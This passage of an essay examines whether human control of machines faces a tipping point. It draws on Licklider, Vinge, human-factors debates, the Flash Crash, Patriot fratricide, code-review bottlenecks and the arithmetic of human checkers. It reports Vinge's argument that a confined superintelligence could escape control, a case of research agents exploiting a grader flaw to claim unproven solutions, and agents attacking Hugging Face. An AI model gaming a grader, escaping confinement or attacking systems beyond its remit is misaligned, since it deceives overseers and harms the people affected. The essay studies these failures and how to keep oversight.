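# Partnership, Merger or Displacement: Is There a Tipping Point in Human Control of Machines?

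## Three forecasts for people and intelligent machines

Forecasts about the long-run relationship between human and machine intelligence fall into three broad groups. The first is partnership, in which people stay in charge and keep doing better with machines than either would alone. The second is merger, in which people keep pace with machines by physically joining with them, for example through devices that connect a brain to a computer. The third is displacement, in which faster and more autonomous machines come to make the decisions that people now make.

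All three forecasts are older than today's AI systems, and they overlap more than their labels suggest. The classic text of the partnership view concedes that machines may win in the end, and the classic text of the displacement view includes a plan for merger. Much of the disagreement is about timing and whether the change will at some moment become impossible to stop. People who expect such a moment often call it a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change feeds itself and is hard to reverse.

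### Partnership, perhaps for an interim

Licklider (1960), a psychologist who had turned to computing, gave the partnership view its classic statement in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He hoped people and computers would work together as closely as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. At the time, a user might wait a week for a computer to run a program.

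His evidence was a modest record of his own working hours, kept in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case, he spent several hours putting data from six experiments into comparable form before he could see, within a few seconds, how they compared on how well listeners understood speech over noise.

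Licklider observed only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but his figure allows a rough calculation. If a machine took over the whole 85% and needed no time for it, 100 hours of work would shrink to 15, and the person would get through almost seven times as much. Improving the machine further could not raise that number, because the person's own work would take up all the remaining time.

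Licklider divided the work between people and computers according to what each did well. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle the rare situations that no program covered, which he thought were together too common to neglect. Computers would test the hypotheses against data, run the simulations and do the clerical work between decisions. He qualified the human role, writing that people would supply the goals and motivations "at least in the early years".

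Licklider also described a failed partnership. Designers of some large information and control systems in the 1950s had aimed for full automation and fallen short, so the remaining operators mainly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines", since the person is there to help the machine. A visitor to the control room might not be able to tell such a system from a partnership, because both put a person at a console.

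Licklider did not count on the partnership lasting either. Partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone might do most of the thinking in the distant future, and he called the time before that a "fairly long interim". A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant problem solving on their own before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen to use it, but he remarked that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. That range excludes very little, but he did commit himself to an order of events, with partnership first and the dominance of machines, if it came, afterwards.

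Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, worked out how such a partnership might keep improving. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He listed four means of augmentation (artifacts, language, methodology and training) and treated the trained person and the other three means as one system to improve. The computer was only part of that system. In his *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, he stressed close and continuous interaction with the computer, which would change how people attack problems.

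Engelbart's main illustration is an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". As the architect tries out layouts, the computer redraws the hillside and fetches handbook data. It also calculates that one window will reflect sunlight strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but the architect decides whether to move the window.

Engelbart's research strategy is most relevant to the idea of a tipping point. He proposed to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added ability to pursue the next ones, starting with tools for computer programmers, who could then build better tools. He expected one improvement to lead to a series of others, with total gains comparable to those in personal travel since horses and sailing boats. Later writers came to fear this kind of self-reinforcing process, but in Engelbart's version a person takes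 part in every cycle and becomes more capable as a result.

### Displacement, and merger as a way through it

The best-known statement of the displacement view came three decades later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

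Vinge reasoned that technical progress would go much faster once something more intelligent than people drove it. That progress would include creating still more intelligent successors, each after a shorter wait than the last. The statistician I. J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vinge thought the result would be a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

Vinge did not think people could prevent it. He argued that laws against building such machines would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids them only ensures that someone else gets them first. He thought confinement would fail too, because the machine would think much faster than its captors. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One hour for the masters would give the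 prisoner about 114 years to come up with helpful advice that would also secure their release.

Both arguments have gaps. The first depends on the assumption that competitors cannot reach an agreement they can check and enforce, and the second on the assumption that faster thinking produces insight. Vinge had doubts about the second assumption, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight. He also said that if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and there would be very powerful computers that never "woke up".

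Several of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed involve people. Biologists might improve the brain itself, or the connection between user and computer might become so intimate that the user would count as superhuman. He called the routes that combine people with computers "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in human beings. The milder projects on his list are hard to tell apart from Licklider's partnership. They include teams of people and programs at chess tournaments, and decision aids that take guidance as well as give it.

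Other projects would literally merge people with machines. Vinge estimated that a link into the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and later the entrepreneur Elon Musk developed this part of the idea into a separate programme, in which brain interfaces would let people keep up with AI.

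Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer path, but he could not show that it was. Amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and a mind that grew out of a human one would keep the evolved habit of treating competition as deadly. The best outcome he could picture was humans becoming their own successors. Even then, a mind that kept growing for long enough might have little sympathy left for the person it had once been. Merger on these terms looks like a gentler form of displacement. Anyone who offers it as a real alternative has to explain why the human part would stay in control.

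### The dispute in human-factors research

The most direct argument between the partnership and displacement views took place in human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines. Its researchers describe control in terms of loops. A person is in the loop when the machine waits for approval of each action, like a car that suggests changing lanes but does nothing until the driver agrees. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene, as when the car steers along the motorway and the driver stays ready to take the wheel. A person is out of the loop when the machine acts without approval or supervision, as in a driverless taxi, where the passenger names a destination and can then read a book. Such a taxi reduces human control, but *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that it could hardly work in any other way, because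 no passenger could specify every movement and a split-second swerve leaves no time to consult anyone.

Peter Hancock, a psychologist who has studied automation since the 1980s, thinks that movement between these positions goes in only one direction. His paper *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions* appeared in 2021 with commentaries by colleagues. According to Kieslich (2021), in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*, Hancock described a near future in which machines become truly independent agents. He saw both great promise and existential threats in this, and suggested measures people could take in advance.

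Hancock has since extended the argument to work. Engineers first took people out of moment-to-moment control and made them supervisors. He thinks the natural next step is to remove the supervisors, then the people who maintain the systems, and perhaps even those who design them. He points to mines without miners and dairy farms without farmers. He observes that nobody voted on these changes. Firms made them for profit, which depends on the cost of the work regardless of who does it. People compare poorly with machines because, he estimates, practice improves human performance about threefold at best. Machines also need not act at a pace that suits human perception unless their builders impose one, and Hancock sees no sign that the builders are doing so.

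Robots are getting better, and employers are also redesigning tasks and workplaces to accommodate them. Hancock suggests that together these changes may eventually leave no room for human contributions in most workplaces. He doubts that legislators will intervene on behalf of people, because excluding them will at first seem safe and productive, even moral. He offers these predictions as a deliberate provocation and concedes that people may still do most of the work today.

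Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the premise that human control must shrink as automation grows. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) attributed several disasters to what he called an autonomy-first approach: stock-market flash crashes, deadly failures of autonomous missile systems in the second Iraq War, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. He proposes treating automation and human control as separate scales, so that a design can score high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, but its owner decides what to photograph, when to press the button and which pictures to keep. The goal, as he has put it elsewhere, is "to ensure human control while increasing the level of automation". He made the same case in a public lecture in June 2024, announced in PSW Science's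 *The 2,499th Meeting of the Society* (2024).

The accidents are good evidence that taking control away from people can go badly wrong, but weaker evidence that people can always stay in control. A driverless taxi about to hit a cyclist doesn't have time to wait for a person's decision, as a camera does.

On the question of what people are still needed for, Shneiderman gave a list with eight entries. Seven are skills:

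- memory that draws on deep experience;
- perception that picks out what matters;
- the ability to imagine possible futures and create new opportunities;
- trained movement;
- fluency with tools, including mathematics and language;
- working well with other people;
- the capacity to improve one's own expertise and pass it on.

The remaining entry is that people accept moral and legal responsibility for their actions. Hancock replied that such lists have a long and poor history. Paul Fitts and his colleagues wrote a famous one in 1951 of what "men are better at", and Hancock sees Shneiderman's list as a newer form of the same hope, which will also fade. He adds that advocates of partnership tend to picture creative work much like their own, whereas most people's work is more routine.

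This reply has some force against the seven skills, because each is an ability that a machine might come to match, and researchers can test whether it has. The reply is much weaker against the entry on responsibility. Responsibility is a status that courts, employers and other people assign, and a machine does not acquire it by performing well. Institutions could stop requiring a human to answer for what happens, but someone would have to decide to make that change.

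Shneiderman and Hancock disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Shneiderman argues that designers can combine high automation with high control, while Hancock argues that commercial pressure will mostly keep them from doing so. Both could be right, in which case the outcome would depend on what influences designers. Kieslich, who agrees that the growth of AI is unstoppable, names public opinion as one such influence. Exaggerated hopes and excessive fears both affect how a society adopts autonomous systems, so development that looks settled to engineers may still change direction unexpectedly or stall.

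Official policy, at least as stated, supports Shneiderman's position. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a set of replies to his 2021 essay, noted that more than 50 countries had endorsed international guidelines with a "human-centric" goal. The contributor also complained that governments had paid little attention to measuring whether their AI policies succeeded. The discipline's professional body, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), also wants people to have the final say. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, published by HFES, describes the ability to override an AI system's actions as essential, particularly where safety is at stake.

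Experts outside the discipline also disagree. In 2023 the Pew Research Center and Elon University published a canvass of 540 technology experts, 56% of whom expected that designers would not make it easy by 2035 for people to control most decisions that involve technology. The other 44% expected that they would. Shneiderman, one of the respondents, repeated his hope for systems that "augment, amplify and enhance our lives". David Weinberger, a writer on technology, raised another possibility, that as people delegate higher-order decisions to machines, they may start to reassess how much they valued autonomy. The organisers invited the participants, who chose whether to answer, so the percentages describe only the people who replied.

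### What would count as a tipping point

Displacement could happen with or without a tipping point. "Tipping point" needs a stricter meaning than "a very large change", and three conditions can define it. First, the system must start to behave differently at some threshold. Second, past that threshold, the change must reinforce itself, so that each step makes the next one larger or more likely. Third, the change must be much harder to reverse than it was to make.

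A steady trend can displace people completely and still fail all three. Suppose an organisation takes 100 kinds of decision and hands five of them to machines every year. After twenty years people decide nothing. The number handed over was the same every year, and no handover caused the next. A manager who changed her mind in the twelfth year could have taken decisions back as fast as the organisation had given them up. Lift operators, one of Hancock's examples, come close to this case, since hardly anyone employs them now but a building owner could still hire one next week.

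A small change in the assumptions gives a different result. Suppose that once machines make a good part of the decisions, each handover encourages the next, because staff lose practice and suppliers arrange their procedures around the machine. Suppose also that when machines make few decisions, people drift back to doing the work themselves. If *x* is the share of decisions that machines make, a simple rule with these properties is:

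change in *x* per year = 2 × *x* × (1 − *x*) × (*x* − 0.4)

The numbers are invented, and only the shape of the rule matters. At exactly 40%, the share stays the same. If an organisation starts at 35%, the share falls by about two percentage points in the first year and is down to 3% after seven years. If it starts at 45%, the share rises by about two and a half points in the first year and reaches 99% after seven. The second organisation can still go back, but it would have to reclaim about 59 percentage points at once, because after any smaller retreat the share would still be above 40% and would climb again.

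In their early years, the steady trend and the self-reinforcing one can look much the same, because in both, machines make somewhat more decisions each year. A rising trend is therefore not enough to establish that a tipping point is near. What some researchers call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, could follow either pattern. Telling the two apart requires finding out whether each handover makes the next more likely and how hard it would be to undo.

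Writers who warn of a point of no return also have different thresholds in mind. The *performance threshold* is the point at which adding a person to a machine no longer improves the result. Licklider had something like it in mind when he conceded that machines might outdo the human brain in most of its functions. The *acceleration threshold* is the point at which AI contributes enough to AI research to keep progress speeding up without more human researchers. Vinge's runaway depends on it. The *control threshold* is the point beyond which people can no longer take decisions back from machines without unbearable losses.

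Crossing one of these thresholds does not mean crossing the others. Pocket calculators passed the performance threshold for long division decades ago, and people can still choose not to use them. A laboratory could pass the acceleration threshold while its managers remained able and willing to halt the work. Crossing the control threshold does not require a capable machine. A company that has dismissed everyone who understood a process may be unable to do without the software that replaced them, even if the software does the job worse.

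The performance threshold meets only part of the definition of a tipping point, because crossing it doesn't start a self-reinforcing process or prevent a return. The acceleration threshold involves self-reinforcement, and the control threshold is hard to reverse. Vinge's forecast requires all three thresholds, with self-improving machines driving the change. Hancock's could come true without the acceleration threshold, because in his account the change is driven by firms looking for cheaper ways to get work done.

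## When machines act faster than people can respond

A person can correct a machine only after noticing what it has done, and a fast machine may have finished by then. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned about this delay in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But understanding it might take them much longer than the machine needs to do its work, and their criticism would then come far too late to matter.

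An operator can lose control of a machine that is no cleverer than they are. Wiener's simplest example was a driver whose car hits a wall before he can process what he senses and stop. He also mentioned the draughts-playing programs of the day, which, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who had written them.

An off switch is not enough either, because the operator may not know when to use it until too late. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped.

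### Three kinds of speed

The driver has no time to react because a single action happens too fast. The factory owner had six months, and a telephone call to the factory would have been quick enough, but he lost track of the whole project and lacked the information that would have prompted him to call. The speed at which people choose goals also matters. Wiener thought that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interfere, people must be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

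The amount a machine does before anyone corrects it is its rate of work multiplied by the delay, which includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and making the decision take effect. A program that sends 1,000 orders a second will send 2,000 before a person who needs two seconds can stop it, while a slower program that sends one order a minute will send more, 2,880, if nobody looks at it for two days. Knowing how fast a machine acts is therefore of little use without also knowing how long people take to respond.

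### Human review as the bottleneck

On longer projects, people usually try to keep control by reviewing the machine's work before using it. The faster the machine gets, the more of the total time this review takes up. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the general pattern in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

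1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, of which 10 are human review, and machines do the other 90 hours of work 20 times faster. That work now takes 4.5 hours, so the whole job takes 14.5 hours. This is a speed-up of 6.9, which matches the formula.

| Who does what | Work (hours) | Review (hours) | Total (hours) | Review's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
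| Machines work 20 times faster, people review | 4.5 | 10 | 14.5 | 69% |
| Machines work instantly, people review | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Machines work and review 20 times faster | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |

As long as people do the review, no machine can make the job more than ten times faster. Licklider's figures for his own working day show a similar limit, set by the 15% of the work left to the person.

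The table also shows how the temptation to automate the review grows. When people did everything, a review 20 times faster would have saved 9.5 hours out of 100, and few managers would have taken a risk for that. Once machines do the rest of the work, it saves the same 9.5 hours out of 14.5, so the job takes about a third of the time. The reviewer now looks like the problem, despite working as fast as before. Competition between firms adds to the pressure to automate the review.

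The mismatch is worse for a stream of jobs. In a 40-hour week, one reviewer can check four jobs, while the machine can finish almost nine. Unless the firm slows the machine down, the queue grows by nearly five unreviewed jobs every week.

The calculation assumes that review cannot begin until the work is complete and that one person does all the reviewing. Two reviewers who split the job evenly would reduce the total to 9.5 hours, and checking only a sample of the work would also save time. But the calculation also assumes that machine-made work takes no longer to review than human work, and it may take longer. People can read and judge only so fast, a limit that researchers sometimes express in bits per second.

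### What happened to review at one company

Software development is a good place to look for this bottleneck because programmers record their reviews. To change a shared program, a programmer usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can examine before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

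The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools. They accounted for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their preferred, more cautious estimate was that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46. Even this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

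By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that at least one human had reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled the extra demand by approving more pull requests without comment.

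He and colleagues looked for damage and found little. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Either the automated reviewers caught most of what people would have caught, or the harm takes longer to show up. These measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet, and they don't show whether anyone at the company still understands the code. The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and encouraged their use, so other firms may see smaller changes.

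Studies of open-source software give a less uniform picture. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI assistance were closed without explicit review. In this sample, contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Reviewers who divided their attention sensibly would probably scrutinize the non-owners' work more closely.

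*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations involved in AI. The rate of human review stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written ones, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The very low rates were concentrated among people the study calls "fleet operators", whose review rate fell from around 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A study by He and colleagues found something similar inside their company. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The quantity of work apparently overwhelmed reviewers, regardless of whether a person or AI had written it.

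When people do review AI-written code, they may need more time. At the company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, although they didn't go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, reports that AI-generated code did need more rounds, 11.8% more. In the worked example, a review that took 20% longer would raise the total from 14.5 hours to 16.5.

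### Markets that move faster than traders

Traders cannot put a falling price on hold the way a software team can leave a pull request in a queue. On 6 May 2010, fifty years to the day after Wiener's article appeared in *Science*, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and securities markets, published the official account of this Flash Crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

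One firm had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for nine minutes and then began selling too. They then traded contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the trading volume and so made the program sell faster.

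The fault in the rule is that volume can rise without any new buyers. If, for example, 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500. Whoever chose the rule presumably took high volume as a sign that many people wanted to buy.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, in thirteen minutes. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure eased, some buyers returned, and prices steadied once trading resumed at 2:45:33. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (IFM, 2011). In SEC (2010) slides, prepared less than three weeks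 after the crash, the rebound also begins with the pause.

The five-second pause in trading was too short for anyone to work out what was happening in the market. It helped because people had decided in advance when trading should stop, and a machine could apply their decision at once. We can't be sure from one event that prices would have kept falling without the pause, but its timing is good evidence that it helped.

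The safeguard had gaps. It covered only the E-Mini, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a second shortage of buyers began at about the same time. The selling program also kept running until 2:51, when the market was already rising. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade, but regulators hypothesized that it made matters worse because no other exchange also slowed down, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. An advisory committee later judged that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In June 2010 the SEC approved pauses for individual shares.

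The Flash Crash took minutes, but some price movements end before a person could notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) claimed in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that below about one second the market becomes a different kind of system, made up entirely of machines. They had described their method in a preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012). They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, or more than ten per trading day.

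The researchers set the limit of human response at roughly 650 milliseconds, the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate. They tested whether the sizes of the price movements followed a power law, a pattern in which large events are rarer than small ones by a constant proportion. Movements that lasted more than a second fitted the pattern well, but the fit broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than around 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than around 950.

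Their explanation is crowding. In their model, traders choose among 2^(*m*+1) strategies, where *m* is the number of recent price movements they take into account. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are only 16 strategies, so 100 traders must share them and will often buy or sell together. With *m* = 9 there are 1,024, and few of the traders share one. Doubling the number of traders doubles the typical price swing in the crowded market, but raises it by at most 41% in the uncrowded one.

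The weak point is inferring who caused an event from how long it lasted. Johnson and colleagues did not know who had made the trades, and they acknowledged that other explanations might fit their data. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) offer another explanation in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*. They studied 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events shorter than 1.5 seconds in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen just before an event, and the biggest jumps came after relatively little trading. This suggests that sellers or buyers had briefly withdrawn their offers, so the next order moved the price a long way. In earlier data from 2007 and 2008, single large orders had set off 60% of the events.

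On this account, one badly timed order placed by a person can cause a half-second crash, whether people or machines are trading. The paper allows that other mechanisms may also operate. Its evidence weakens the claim that a separate all-machine market exists below one second. Still, nobody can step in before such an event ends, whoever starts it.

### Missile defence and "flash war"

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so its builders would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points with a strategy that the country would not survive.

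Militaries already use automatic weapons where people are too slow, mainly in missile defence. A missile that flies at 700 metres per second and first appears on radar 25 kilometres away will arrive in about 36 seconds. In that time the crew must identify it, decide whether to fire and leave the interceptor enough time to reach it. If several missiles came at once, the crew would have a few seconds for each decision.

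The US Army's Patriot system shows how little human supervision may achieve at that pace. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The operators formally had the power to prevent the shootings, but they had little time, and most of what they knew about the targets came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

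Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, has applied the lesson of the Flash Crash to war. If two countries deploy weapons that respond automatically to each other, a mistake on one side could set off a "flash war", in which the weapons shoot at each other before any commander understands what started it. Scharre points out that a financial exchange can stop trading for everyone, but no one has the authority to pause fighting between enemies. There has been no flash war so far, and the argument depends on governments letting automatic systems start attacks as well as intercept them. Governments can decide whether to allow this, and they can agree on limits with each other, though checking compliance would be hard.

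The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must generally review new autonomous weapons. The directive exempts certain systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles, under human supervision, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Human supervision is least likely to change the outcome in these situations.

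### Incidents that people had time to stop

Trading programs and missile batteries act within seconds. But AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one, often work for hours or days. In two recent cases, people had time to intervene.

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes a simulated research conference, run by Google DeepMind, in which 100 agents tried to solve 71 mathematical problems. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 472*, the run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader that let it get credit without a real proof. The exploit spread through the group, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

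The agents' instructions had forbidden cheating, and 24 of the 100 objected and refused to take part. Several sent reports through the organisers' feedback channel, but no one was monitoring it during the run. A person could have read one of those reports and stopped the experiment well within 27 minutes. Most of the agents never learned of the flaw, so a system that works at machine speed doesn't automatically detect what is happening inside it.

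The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, unfolded more slowly. OpenAI's agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source and moved to contain them. These dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and coverage in *Fortune*. Faster human reactions would have made little difference to the week's delay, but better monitoring or an automatic limit on what the agents could reach might have helped.

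### Does speed lead to displacement?

In some settings, machines act faster than people can judge. People cannot correct a machine during such an action, but they can still do so before it starts and after it finishes. After the Flash Crash, for example, regulators studied the event for months and changed the rules. Proponents of the displacement view often treat speed as decisive because they assume that people who cannot keep up with a machine cannot correct it and so lose control of it.

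How much control people keep therefore depends on how much harm a machine can do before they respond. If they can recover from that harm, they can learn from it and change the machine. People can usually recover from a half-second price swing, though some who trade during it cannot. A fatal plane crash leaves the crew no chance to correct the machine, and a nuclear exchange might leave nobody alive to do so. In such cases, a single fast action could take people past the control threshold.

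A limit that people set in advance reduces the harm however fast the machine acts, because no one has to react in time. In the earlier example, a program that sends 1,000 orders a second would send 2,000 before a person could stop it. If its designers allow it 500 orders in total, it will stop at 500, even if no one is watching.

But people can only limit what they have thought of. The firm that sold its E-Mini contracts had limited the program's share of trading but set no minimum price. Patriot's designers had written rules for recognising a hostile missile, and a friendly aircraft met them. A limit of 500 orders does not prevent one of them from being ruinous. A designer can guard against some unforeseen cases with a cruder rule, such as stopping whenever conditions look unusual. But the machine will then often stop for no good reason, and its owner will be tempted to loosen the rule.

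Faster machines also make the choice of goals more important. Suppose a manager reconsiders her team's goals once a month, after 160 working hours. When each job took 100 hours, the team finished 1.6 jobs a month. At 14.5 hours per job it finishes 11, and once machines also do the review it finishes 32. If she chose the wrong goal at the start of the month, all 32 jobs serve it. To limit that to 1.6 jobs, she would have to reconsider the goals every working day.

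## What people still add to a capable machine

A person and a machine can together beat the better of the two only if they make mistakes on different cases, because when both are wrong, the pair usually has no correct answer to choose. Someone also has to know which one is wrong when the other is right.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that tried the same kind of teamwork between people and AI on different tasks. In one task, which was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, while people who saw the AI's answer before giving their own reached 69%. In another, which was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, people alone scored 81%, and people with the AI's help reached 90%.

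If the mistakes of people and AI were unrelated, at least one of the two was right on about 88% of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95% of the birds. A correct answer was probably available most of the time in both tasks, but people chose between the answers well enough to outperform the AI only in the bird task. In the hotel task, they would have done better to copy the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than a machine at a task are also bad at deciding when to trust it.

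### When a checker helps

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision. Whether that person improves the result depends on three quantities. Suppose the machine is right with probability *p*. The person corrects a share *d* of its errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers. Together they are right with probability:

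*p* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *d*

This is higher than *p* only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil, so that (1 − *p*) × *d* is greater than *p* × *f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*d* / *f* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The left side measures how well the person can tell the machine's errors from its correct answers. The right side is the number of correct answers the machine gives for every error, which is 4 at 80% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. As the machine improves, the person has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that they could change by mistake.

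Take a checker who corrects half of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides only 5% of its correct answers, a ratio of 10. Over 10,000 cases, she has these effects:

| Machine's accuracy | Ratio needed | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1,000 | 400 | 86.0% |
| 95% | 19 | 250 | 475 | 92.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 50 | 495 | 94.6% |

The checker is equally skilled in every row, but she raises the first machine's accuracy by six percentage points and lowers the last one's by more than four. She stops helping once the machine's accuracy reaches *d* / (*d* + *f*), which is the simplest form of the performance threshold and is about 91% for her. An organisation that eventually learns the right answers can find out which side of the threshold it is on by counting the answers she changes. She helps if she turns more wrong answers into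 right ones than right answers into wrong ones.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but some are often worse than others. Suppose 99% of the payments a bank's software approves are honest, and letting a fraudulent one through costs 20 times as much as holding up an honest one. The required ratio then falls from 99 to about 5, and the checker in the table is worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth keeping even if the machine is more accurate on average.

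The formula also holds *d* and *f* fixed, but both may change as the machine improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people who rarely correct anything may lose the skill to do so. A checker may also start to approve everything, as some of the code reviewers described earlier apparently did. Then *d* and *f* are both zero, and her review takes time without changing the result. The formula does not include that time.

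The calculation also assumes that the person checks every case. Suppose the machine with 95% accuracy can flag the 1,000 cases in 10,000 where its confidence is lowest, and 600 of its answers to those are right. If the same checker looks only at the flagged cases, she corrects 200 errors and spoils 30 correct answers. Accuracy rises to 96.7%, whereas checking everything would have lowered it to 92.8%. On the flagged cases she needs a ratio of only 1.5. The gain depends on the machine's confidence being a good guide to where it errs, and on the checker doing as well on difficult cases as on ordinary ones.

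### From Advanced Chess to correspondence chess

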